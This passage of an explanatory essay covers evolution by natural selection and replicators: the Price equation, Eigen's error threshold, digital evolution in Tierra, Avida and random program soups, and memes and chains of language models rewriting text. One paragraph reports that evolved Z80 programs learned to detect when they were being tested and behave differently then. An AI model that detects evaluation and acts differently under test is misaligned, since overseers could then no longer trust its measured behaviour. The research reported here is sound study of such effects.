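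The Price equation also shows why Lewontin's three conditions do not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example by Robert Brandon in which richer people have more children and the children of rich parents tend to be rich. Wealth varies, affects fitness and is strongly inherited. But children also tend to be a little poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of selection, so the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last.

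In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three individuals have height 1 and three have height 2. Five leave one offspring each, of the same height as the parent. The sixth, a tall one, leaves seven offspring whose average height is 1.57. Tall individuals are fitter on average and have taller offspring on average, yet the population's average height remains 1.5. Something similar could happen if people copied one model more than any other, but mostly in cut-down versions.

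The trait can also be fitness itself. If copying is perfect, the Price equation reduces to a version of a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. Average fitness then rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the table above, it rises from 1.16 to about 1.19. It keeps rising until every agent has a fitness of 1.5, the highest value present at the start, then stops because no variation is left. As Harris points out, the theorem no longer holds once copying introduces appreciable changes, because most mutations in living things lower fitness.

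The equation is true of any population, whatever caused its changes, so it cannot be used to tell whether a change was due to natural selection. The covariance is positive whenever high scorers leave more copies, even if they do so by luck. Okasha has suggested separating selection from luck by comparing the number of offspring individuals actually left with their expected number. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual may leave exactly the expected number by accident. This objection seems correct, so anyone studying a population of agents has to find out why some were copied more, for instance by altering the trait and seeing whether the rate of copying changes.

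### The error threshold

Copying errors become more damaging as a sequence gets longer. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in the 1970s that beyond a certain length, selection cannot preserve even the best sequence.

A simplified version of his argument takes a few lines. Suppose that the best sequence has *L* symbols, that each symbol has a probability *u* of being miscopied, and that the sequence produces *s* times as many copies as its rivals. (Here *s* is a copying advantage, not the chance of lasting in the earlier table of molecules.) A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, which is close to *e*^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. The best sequence therefore produces *s* × *e*^(−*uL*) perfect copies for every copy that a rival produces. It can hold its place only if this number exceeds 1, which requires

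*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

With *s* = 10 and *u* = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. As the best sequence's length approaches this limit, its eventual share of the population falls steadily.

| Length in symbols | Chance of a perfect copy | Perfect copies for each copy by a rival | Eventual share of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 6.1 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.4 | 4% |
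| 3,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 0% |

A sequence of 3,000 symbols still copies ten times as fast as its rivals, but 95% of its copies contain errors and compete with the perfect ones. The perfect copies eventually disappear, even though no better sequence has replaced them.

Because the formula contains the logarithm of *s*, accuracy matters much more than copying advantage. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 doubles the maximum length, but so does halving the error rate. With an advantage of only 5% and one error per thousand symbols, selection could preserve no more than about 49 symbols. The simple model counts every error as harmful, but many changes to a gene or a text make no difference. If *u* counts only the harmful errors, the maximum length is greater.

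The error threshold hardly affects model weights, which computers copy almost without error. It matters when the copying process rewrites the thing copied. Suppose people pass on a 500-word prompt by having a language model restate it each time, and each word has a 1% chance of a harmful change. Fewer than one copy in 150 would be free of harmful changes, so the prompt would have to leave roughly 150 times as many copies as its rivals to survive intact. Copying the prompt from a saved file avoids this problem, as does saving every version of an agent before changing it.

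Even far below the threshold, errors affect which variants selection favours. A variant whose slightly altered copies still work can beat a faster variant whose altered copies mostly fail. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because they picture fitness as a landscape in which the more tolerant variant sits on a broader, flatter peak. Under Harris's formula for long-run growth, a population with ten mutable traits grows at about 61% of the maximum rate on a peak ten times as wide as a typical mutation, but at only 21% on a peak about three times as wide as a typical mutation. The population on the narrower peak would need a maximum growth rate about three times as high to win. Harris reports that experiments on virus evolution have confirmed the effect.

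### Whether evolution needs replicators

Lewontin's conditions require heredity but not replicators. In a 2000 paper, Godfrey-Smith uses this to object to Dawkins and Hull. He argues that, for evolution by natural selection, offspring need only resemble their parents more than two randomly chosen individuals resemble each other. Faithful copying is one way to produce this resemblance, and it happens to be the usual way on Earth.

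An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that selection can have an effect without anything that deserves to be called copying. One parent has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, and another has size 1 and leaves four. The offspring resemble their parents only slightly, averaging 0.85 and 0.90 respectively. The average size still rises from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the offspring. Perfect copying would raise it to 0.893, so a fifth of the gain remains despite poor heredity.

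The Encyclopedia also gives a version of the example in which the offspring in each family average exactly their parent's size. The larger parent has four offspring, two smaller than itself and two larger. Selection still has its full effect on average size, even though the larger parent left no copy of itself.

Godfrey-Smith adds that offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population, so no fixed level of copying accuracy short of perfection is sufficient. Models fine-tuned from the same base model behave alike in most respects. If a new model matches its parent on 99% of tests but also matches every other model in the population on 99%, it has inherited nothing that selection could use. A much less accurate copy could carry heritable differences if the population were more varied.

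The philosopher James Griesemer also wants to replace replication with reproduction, but he defines reproduction more strictly. According to Godfrey-Smith, Griesemer requires part of the parent's material to become part of the offspring, as happens when a cell divides, but does not require the two to be similar. Griesemer also stresses development, since most organisms have to grow before they can reproduce. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is retroviruses, which copy their RNA into DNA and then back into RNA, and build a new coat each time. The new virus need not contain any part of the old one, yet retroviruses evolve. A file sent to another computer contains none of the original's material either, so a strict requirement of material overlap would mean that software cannot reproduce. According to the Encyclopedia, Griesemer thinks this reading interprets the requirement too strictly, and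 his main concern is that parents cause their offspring.

The origin of life poses a further challenge, because if selection could act before there were any replicators, it may have produced them. Lewontin describes a proposal by the biochemist Alexander Oparin that droplets of organic molecules grew by absorbing material, broke up, and differed in stability and growth according to their composition. Such droplets could have undergone selection without a template molecule. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue on similar grounds that the division into replicators and interactors is sufficient for Darwinian evolution but not necessary. The Encyclopedia summarises simulations by the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat of populations that began without heredity. When he let small random mutations raise or lower the accuracy of inheritance, the populations tended to evolve towards replication.

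Dawkins could accept much of this, since his own story begins with stable molecules that do not copy themselves. He could also point out that sexual animals are not replicators but evolve because their genes are. Godfrey-Smith concedes that the most important inheritance on Earth relies on replicators and that inheritance without them may only ever play a limited role in worlds like ours. He cites Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's cautious argument that, in living systems, only the template copying of DNA and RNA can reliably transmit an open-ended range of forms.

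Another reply is that when offspring differ from their parents, something besides selection has introduced new variation, which a theorist can count as a kind of mutation. The replicator account then describes what selection would do by itself. Bourrat, in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, examines whether selection requires perfect inheritance in roughly this sense. The reply reconciles the two accounts, but it makes replicators part of an idealised description, so a population no longer has to contain them. It also depends on how finely parent and offspring are described. As the Encyclopedia notes, they may count as copies in a coarse description but not in a finer one, and the replicator account includes no rule for choosing between them.

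Dawkins's argument is stronger as an account of how complex adaptations arise. Suppose offspring inherit only a fifth of their parent's difference from the average, as in the example of the two parents. An individual one unit better than average then has offspring 0.2 units better, grandchildren 0.04 and great-grandchildren 0.008. Continued selection can still raise the population's average as long as new variation keeps appearing, but a particular combination of parts that works well together is lost within a few generations. Heredity can also reverse the effect of selection. If tall parents reliably had short children, selecting tall parents would make the next generation shorter.

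Evolution by natural selection therefore does not strictly require replicators, and Dawkins's principle holds up better as a claim about cumulative adaptation than as a law covering every case. Long and intricate structures need inheritance accurate enough to stay below the error threshold, and replicators are the best-understood way to achieve that accuracy. Dawkins's bet about life elsewhere may also still be right, since life complex enough for astronauts to notice would presumably have evolved such inheritance, whatever it started with. In practice, the difference is often one of degree, and Godfrey-Smith's later work compares populations by how closely they approach the clearest Darwinian cases.

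Accurate copying also matters when AI systems design their successors instead of copying themselves. In Harris's model of that process, average fitness can fall towards zero instead of rising. But it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself.

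## Evolution among self-copying programs in the laboratory

Self-copying programs allow a fairly direct test of Dawkins's claim that replicators other than genes would also evolve. Researchers can start with a single program, let it multiply for thousands of generations and then inspect every ancestor of the survivors. The theory behind these experiments is older than both Dawkins's claim and the computers that could run them.

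### Von Neumann's automaton

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how complex a machine must be before its descendants can become more complex than it is. He proposed a machine that carries a description of itself and uses the description in two ways.

φ(M) denotes the description of a machine M. A constructor, A, reads φ(M) and builds M. A copier, B, duplicates φ(M) without interpreting it. A control unit, C, runs A and B in turn and attaches the new description to the new machine. If the machine A + B + C carries the description φ(A + B + C), it builds another A + B + C and attaches a copy of the description, so the offspring can also reproduce.

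The machine must follow the description to build a new machine, and copy the description so that the new machine can build offspring of its own. Because the description is copied separately, it does not need to contain a full description of itself, which would be as impossible as fitting a box inside another of the same size.

This arrangement also allows the machine to pass on mutations. Suppose it has a further part, D, that does something other than reproduce. If an accident alters the passage describing D, the constructor builds an offspring with the altered part, and the copier copies the altered passage for later generations. If an accident damages D itself, the offspring still gets a normal D. By the injury test, the description is therefore the replicator and the machine is its vehicle. A mutation in the passages for A, B or C would usually leave the offspring sterile, so von Neumann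 expected complexity to grow through changes to D. Biologists later found a similar arrangement in cells, which read DNA to make proteins and copy it in a separate process.

Von Neumann designed his self-copying machine on an imaginary grid of cells, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. The first complete implementation, published in 1995, used 32 states. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315, and copying itself once took 63 billion steps. Such machines are poor subjects for experiments because they copy themselves so slowly and almost any accident destroys them, but they show that a machine can in principle pass on improvements.

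### Core War and Tierra

An ordinary computer can run a program's bytes as instructions or copy them as data, which makes the double use of a description easy. Core War, a programming game from 1984, relies on this. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes how players write programs called warriors in a simple language, Redcode, and a simulator loads them into a shared memory of typically 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last warrior still running wins. Some warriors scatter instructions that halt any opponent that runs them. Others search for opponents before attacking, or copy themselves to many places in memory.

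Core War programs can copy themselves, but the biologist Thomas Ray thought they were unlikely to evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that the machine code of real computers is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks a program. Redcode, the language of Core War programs, has about ten basic instructions, but about 10¹¹ if each combination of an instruction and its attached numbers is counted separately.

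Ray therefore designed a simulated computer, Tierra, whose language has 32 instructions, none with a number attached. A Tierran program finds where to jump by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, much as a protein binds to a molecule of the right shape, rather than by using a numbered address. The simulation also prevented evolving code from running directly on real machines, where Ray feared it could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

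Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor and its own block of memory, which other programs can read and run code from but cannot write to. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. The system flips one random bit for roughly every 10,000 instructions that programs run, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 that they copy. Ray started each run with one hand-written ancestor, an 80-instruction program that only copied itself.

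The first parasites could arise from a single mutation. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length and copies that many instructions. A change to instruction 42 can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the end. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions and leaves the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it searches for a copying routine, it may find one in a neighbour and run that code to copy itself.

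Several other ways of life evolved from the same ancestor, and Ray had designed none of them.

| Program | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own routine; the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Exploits even the resistant host |
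| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and takes over the processors of parasites that run its code |
| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes over their processors |

The parasite had less to copy than its host, so it spread quickly. But as hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. In another experiment, Ray switched off mutation and ran 20 sizes of host together. Only eight sizes survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

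These results support Dawkins's broad definition of a replicator. A 45-instruction parasite has no copying routine of its own, yet its instructions influence how many copies it leaves. The results also show that a replicator's fitness can depend on which other replicators are nearby. Speed of reproduction also mattered, as Dawkins would have expected. The University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger* reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

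### Avida and a complex function

Tierra's programs evolved new ways to get copied. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a later system, Avida, to test whether programs could also evolve a complicated ability unrelated to copying. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of its instructions were needed for efficient copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each new program had 0.225 mutations on average and replaced a neighbour or its parent.

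The programs competed for processing time. A program received more time, and so reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The reward grew with difficulty, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to a factor of 32 for the hardest, called EQU. Given two strings, EQU outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, and a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

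| Functions that earned extra processing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions the researchers left unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary. But it never evolved when they rewarded none of them. Although the populations in the last row tested more variants on average than those in the first, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million, they failed because selection had no intermediate steps to preserve. This is the clearest experimental demonstration here of the difference between cumulative selection and random search.

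Lenski and colleagues traced one population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that version of the code. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the ability disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on a change that was harmful when it occurred.

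The ability to perform EQU evolved in steps, even though it depended on many instructions at once. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions, and all but one of the instructions that had changed since the ancestor were in place before EQU appeared.

The researchers anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to doubts that selection can build complex functions, but it leaves open how often an undesigned environment would offer such a series of rewards.

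### Survival of the flattest

In 2001, Claus Wilke, Lenski, Ofria and others used Avida to demonstrate survival of the flattest, in which a slower but mutation-tolerant variant can outcompete a faster one. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) describes the experiment and the theory behind it.

The researchers used each of 40 different Avida programs to found two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the programs that had evolved at the lower mutation rate tended to copy themselves faster. In 12 of the 40 pairs they were at least 1.5 times as fast, and in two of those pairs more than ten times as fast. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster program won when mutations were rare, but the slower one drove it to extinction when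 mutations were common.

Wilke and Adami explain this by multiplying copying speed by the share of offspring that still work. In their example, strain A copies 10% faster than strain B, but a mutation is about twice as likely to ruin a program of strain A as one of strain B. With an average of μ mutations per copy, A grows at a rate of 1.1 × *e*^(−0.4μ) and B at *e*^(−0.2μ).

| Average mutations per copy (μ) | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B | Winner |
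|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | B, very narrowly |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 | B |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 | B |

The lead changes at ln 1.1 / 0.2, or about 0.48 mutations per copy.

The result affects what "survival" can mean in Dawkins's phrase, because a family of related programs survives rather than a single sequence. If survival meant leaving exact copies of one sequence, the faster program would always win, since mutations strike both strains equally often and it makes more exact copies of itself at every mutation rate. It loses because most of its mutated descendants fail, while those of the slower program keep replicating and inherit its tolerance of mutation. The "kinds" of replicator in Dawkins's principle therefore have to be broad enough to include working variants, and a replicator's success has to be judged over many generations.

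By Dawkins's definition, the slower programs' tolerance of mutation was as selfish as fast copying, because it increased the number of their own descendants. They made no sacrifice for the descendants of other programs. Caltech announced the study with the conclusion that unselfish genes may outcompete "selfish genes" when mutation rates are high, which is misleading if "selfish" has Dawkins's meaning.

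Wilke and Adami conceded in 2003 that virologists had no clear evidence of slower viruses beating faster ones in this way, although Harris reports that later experiments on viruses confirmed the effect. Wilke and Adami also did not fully know what made a program tolerant. Programs became more tolerant even when their length was fixed, so extra filler was not necessary. The programs seemed to gain redundancy and lose some highly optimised functions.

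### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first replicators by hand. Others have tried to get one from random code, which would be the software equivalent of the molecule that arose by chance in Dawkins's account. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs by random search and then evolved them further.

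In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Most of the experiments used a language called BFF, in which ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions and the rest do nothing. Two of the instructions copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program for a limited time and then split it again, so a program could overwrite its partner or itself. The system had no scoring, rewards or built-in reproduction.

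In 40% of 1,000 runs, stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds. When one of them, S, ran next to any other program, F, it wrote itself over its partner:

S + F → S + S

The researchers gave each byte in the soup a label that followed it whenever a program copied it. A run began with about eight million different labels. Without self-copiers, the number of different labels fell slowly to about three million, but once a self-copier appeared, the number dropped suddenly and a few labels took over the soup. The researchers also used the labels to find the exact program and round in which the first self-copier arose.

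Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute most self-copiers to programs rewriting themselves and each other, because self-copiers also appeared when the system introduced no random mutations. Chance may play a larger role than this suggests. *BFF* (2026), a later paper on the same system, acknowledges a colleague for pointing out how quickly self-replicators arise at random.

Whether self-copiers arise also depends on the programming language. They arose in several languages and in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor, but not in a minimal language called SUBLEQ. The shortest known handwritten self-copier in languages of that type is considerably longer than those that arose in the other languages. The experiments show that a replicator can arise without a designer or selection for any task, and that it takes over once it exists. But because the outcome depends on the language, they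 cannot be used to estimate how likely the first replicator was on Earth, where nobody supplied an instruction for copying.

Replicators can also die out. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that in Coreworld, an older system, simple two-instruction self-copiers often took over, but a more complex one added by hand disappeared because it copied itself too inaccurately.

### Copying and problem-solving together

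*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) combined a random soup with tasks like Avida's. The experiment used 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided into 32 separate grids, or niches. Each niche's task was to calculate a particular polynomial, such as a quadratic. Passing a test on three inputs made a program up to about three times as likely to be paired with another. Passing did not copy the program, so its solution could spread only if it could also overwrite its partner.

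The first self-copiers to spread used pairs of instructions that each copied two bytes. They needed all 32 bytes for this, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, programs evolved that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks rose as they replaced the first kind.

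The LDIR programs also tolerated mutations better, and they still took over, though more slowly, when the researchers removed the advantage for solving tasks. When LDIR and closely related instructions were removed from the language, another compact method evolved, based on a loop that copies one byte at a time. It took over consistently when solving tasks gave programs an advantage, but had not done so after ten million rounds without tasks. The method of copying therefore evolved, in a direction influenced by the tasks, although von Neumann had expected it to stay fixed.

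In a minority of runs, programs evolved to distinguish the test from pairing, when they could reproduce. The researchers had penalized long calculations only during the test. The system stored the test input in a part of the processor that always held zero during pairing, a difference nobody had intended as a signal. The programs used it to stop early when tested and keep running when paired.

As in Avida, programs solved hard problems by building on solutions to easier ones. With no contact between niches, programs solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy tasks spread into other niches and evolved into solutions to harder ones. Assigning a whole population of 524,288 programs to a single task did not help, and neither did giving partial credit for nearly correct answers.

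Cicala and colleagues also tried a version in which the system copied the programs exactly and automatically. This version solved more of the hard tasks, because the programs had all 32 bytes for arithmetic and always inherited their parents' code intact. Evolved copying led to the same solutions by more varied routes.

### Language models that write Core War programs

Ray avoided Redcode because random changes to its programs nearly always break them. Kumar and colleagues returned to Core War using directed variation instead. They gave a language model a short manual for Redcode and asked it to write warriors, then to modify existing warriors in ways that might improve them. The system used simulated battles to select which versions to keep.

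In the first round, the system evolved a warrior to beat one opponent. Each later round evolved a new warrior to beat all the previous winners at once. The biological comparison is the Red Queen hypothesis, that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their place among rivals that are also adapting.

Warriors evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Between them they beat or drew with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. Over more rounds, the new warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

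A warrior may copy itself around memory during a battle, but it leaves descendants only when the surrounding program stores its code and passes it to the language model for modification. Lewontin's conditions still hold, since the warriors vary, differ in success and pass on much of their code. Ray, however, wanted programs to evolve without anyone else deciding what counted as success, whereas this system has a fixed measure of success and a language model that had already learned about code from people.

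### Whether evolution in software can be open-ended

These experiments show that evolution by differential survival does not depend on chemistry. Copying, inherited variation and competition were enough to produce parasites, resistance and new abilities in software. It is much less clear whether software evolution can keep producing novelty indefinitely, as life on Earth seems to have done.

In Ray's longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between about 400 and 800. Individual sizes continued to rise and fall, but Ray never saw a community thrive at substantially larger sizes. Two communities died out soon after their typical length moved from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected that mutation had overwhelmed them, because he had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew.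 At his copying error rates, about 3% to 8% of an 80-instruction program's copies would contain an error, compared with about a third to two thirds of a 1,000-instruction program's copies.

The designers also fixed much of what could happen. Avida's programs could earn rewards for only nine functions, and the Z80 soup offered a fixed list of polynomials. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the BFF soup runs on a fixed interpreter, the program that determines what each instruction does. It contrasts this with Nils Barricelli's early computer experiments, in which the "norms" define the rules of interaction themselves. Fixed rules don't necessarily prevent diversification, since life has diversified under fixed laws of physics. It matters more whether the evolving programs create new problems for one another. Tierra's programs did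 so when parasites appeared, but only for a while.

The programs' small size is another limit. Those in the random soups had 32 or 64 bytes, while the 70-billion-weight model described earlier is more than four billion times as large as a 32-byte program. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that capping programs at 32 bytes restricted what could evolve, as did giving them no way to cooperate on a task.

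Selection cannot necessarily find every program that a language can express. Avida's language could express EQU, but none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it. This weakens Ray's argument that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity because languages like Tierra's can express any computation. Ray could cite one run in which he favoured large programs and they grew past 23,000 instructions with no apparent limit, but longer programs are not necessarily more complex.

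A more promising reply relies on competition to keep supplying new problems. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2008), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, simulated digital predators and prey and reported open-ended growth in complexity. They attribute this to mutation and the other genetic operations working the same way however complex an organism already is, so nothing in those operations stops the growth. Kumar and colleagues likewise argue for replacing fixed goals with opponents that keep improving. Their results only partly support this, because their warriors became more capable but less varied from run to run, and each additional opponent changed the contest less than the one before.

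Adding niches can also raise the ceiling. When Cicala and colleagues increased the number of niches to 64, programs of the same 32 bytes evolved to calculate sixth-degree polynomials, but the researchers had to supply the extra tasks. It would be stronger evidence of open-ended evolution if a population kept finding new ways of living long after its designers had stopped adding to its world.

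## Ideas and texts as replicators

In the chapter that proposes the law about replicating entities, Dawkins argues that human culture already contains a second replicator, which he calls the meme.

### Memes

A meme is a unit of cultural transmission or imitation. Dawkins's examples are tunes, ideas, catchphrases, clothes fashions, and ways of making pots or building arches. Memes pass from brain to brain when people imitate one another, and some animals have them too. On one island off New Zealand, male birds called saddlebacks had about nine songs between them, which young males learned from their neighbours. P. F. Jenkins, who studied the birds, occasionally saw a new song arise when a bird miscopied an old one. Other young males then learned the new version accurately, and it lasted for years.

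Memes compete for people's time and attention, and for space in newspapers and on library shelves. Dawkins's main claim is that a cultural trait may become common simply because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits the people who carry it. A gene that made people celibate would normally die out. But suppose marriage took up time that a priest could otherwise spend influencing his congregation. The idea that priests should be celibate might then spread to more people than the idea that they should marry, even though its carriers leave no children.

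Blackmore's historical example is the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Hofhuis and Boudry looked for someone who benefited from the mass trials in the German city of Trier, but found that the trials were expensive, brought the persecutors no financial gain and made everyone involved miserable. They concluded that beliefs about witches had evolved in ways that helped the beliefs themselves spread. This is plausible, but finding no beneficiary is weaker evidence than showing that some versions of a belief spread faster than others because of how they differed.

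Dawkins comes closer to showing this with the song "Auld Lang Syne". Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". In his 1989 notes, Dawkins suggests that the *s* and *k* of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who is unsure of the words picks up the wrong version even if only a few people are singing it. He also proposes an experiment in which a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the extra *s* spreads.

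The explanation meets Lewontin's conditions. There are two versions, more learners pick up one than the other, and learners sing what they heard. But "for the sake of" is also a common English phrase, so people might sing it by mistake without having heard anyone else do so. Dawkins allows for something similar with "Rule, Britannia!", where many people sing "Britannia rules the waves" instead of "Britannia, rule the waves". He thinks the wrong version spreads partly because it is easier to understand.

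In his 1989 notes, Dawkins described his designs on human culture as "modest almost to vanishing point", and even in 1976 he admitted to being on "shaky ground" about copying fidelity. His example was that he had passed on the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas in his own words, with a different emphasis and mixed with other people's ideas. He answered that the meme is only what all the people who understand a theory have in common. This risks making copying accurate by definition, since anything that changes in transmission no longer counts as part of the meme.

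### Copying or reconstruction

The anthropologists Dan Sperber and Scott Atran object that people seldom copy ideas. People reconstruct an idea from hints and from what they already know, and the results drift towards forms that human minds find easy, which researchers call cultural attractors. If they are right, a story may stay the same for centuries without selection among rival versions, because everyone who retells it makes the same corrections.

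Blackmore describes Sperber's example of two drawings, a random scribble and a slightly irregular five-pointed star. Suppose people copy each drawing in a chain, with each person seeing only the previous copy. The scribble gets worse, while the star becomes more regular. Sperber argues that the star is not a replicator, because people draw a shape they already know instead of copying the one in front of them. Dawkins takes the same example as a sign of high fidelity. An observer could put the scribbles, but not the stars, in the order people drew them, because errors in the stars do not accumulate.

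Dawkins supported his reply in 1999 with the example of an origami boat, a Chinese junk that children learn to fold by watching one another. Each child learns instructions, such as folding all four corners of a square into the middle. If one child folds a corner crookedly, the next still understands that the corner should go to the middle and doesn't copy the mistake. When a chain of children copies a drawing of the boat, they have no such instructions, so each child's mistakes carry over to the next. Blackmore uses her hands to illustrate this advantage of copying instructions instead of products.

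The injury test gives different results for different kinds of change. Later boats do not inherit a crooked fold, but they do inherit a skipped fold or an extra fold that improves the boat. The instructions are therefore a replicator with respect to their steps. A star is a replicator at most with respect to which familiar shape it is. If someone draws a circle instead, later people will draw circles, but they will not copy an unfamiliar wobble in one line. The star is therefore a limited hereditary replicator, with too few possible forms for much evolution.

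Written language lets readers correct errors while still allowing an unlimited range of forms. Readers can correct a misspelt word because they know the word, and they can also pass on a sentence that nobody has written before. Blackmore reports that Boudry distinguishes a message that merely triggers something already in the receiver's repertoire from one that is new to the receiver, who has to work it out. He counts only the second as replication, even though working it out takes a lot of prior knowledge. This distinction answers the claim that reconstruction always rules out copying, but it leaves open how often reconstruction changes what people pass on.

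### Chains of language models

Language models make this question easier to study, because researchers can run the same chain hundreds of times and save every version. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh instance of the same model, and repeated this for 50 generations. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each model and instruction, they ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts. At every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

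To estimate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

If the slope *s* is zero, every chain is expected to end at the same value wherever it started. If *s* is 1 and *I* is zero, the chains end as far apart as they started. The attractor is the value the line leaves unchanged, *I* / (1 − *s*). With invented values of *I* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.1 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the attractor is about 0.02, and a very toxic text starting at 0.90 ends at 0.11.

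Perez and colleagues found that attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The texts' properties after many generations also often differed significantly from those after one, so testing a single rewrite would have missed part of the effect.

This convergence comes entirely from the transmission term of the Price equation. The selection term is zero because each text in a chain has exactly one successor, so no text leaves more copies than another. Sperber's objection therefore holds in at least one setting, since texts can become alike without competing. But converging on a low toxicity score does not mean converging on the same content, because two equally toxic texts can tell completely different stories.

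In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tracked the exact wording of sentences as models repeatedly rephrased them. Each of four models rephrased the first sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in a row, starting each time from its previous version. When the program always picked the model's most probable next fragment of text, the chains usually settled within a few steps on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Another model, given the same first sentence, alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

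The word "prologue" survived in both chains, while the wording around it came to depend on the model. When the program picked fragments partly at random, the chains produced many more distinct sentences before repeating. Switching between two prompts or two models also added variety, though some sentences still came back. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 rounds, but individual sentences in them often reappeared.

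Repeated rewriting also had a direction in other experiments. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing often ended in two-step cycles, and another study in which models that repeatedly tidied code also converged. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports, as a preliminary result, that a story passed along a chain of 50 agents stayed unchanged for some stretches and changed in bursts between them.

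In these experiments, models were mostly asked to change the text, so the results cannot establish that a text passed between models must drift. If people and programs paste a text instead of restating it, its wording survives.

Outside the laboratory, selection and attraction can act together. Suppose people repost alarming texts twice as often as calm ones, and a language model restates each text before every repost. Restating turns a fraction *m* of the alarming texts into calm ones but never the reverse. The alarming share then settles at 1 − 2*m*, or at zero if *m* is one half or more.

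| Alarming texts that become calm in each restatement | Eventual share of alarming texts |
|---|---|
| 0% (exact copying) | 100% |
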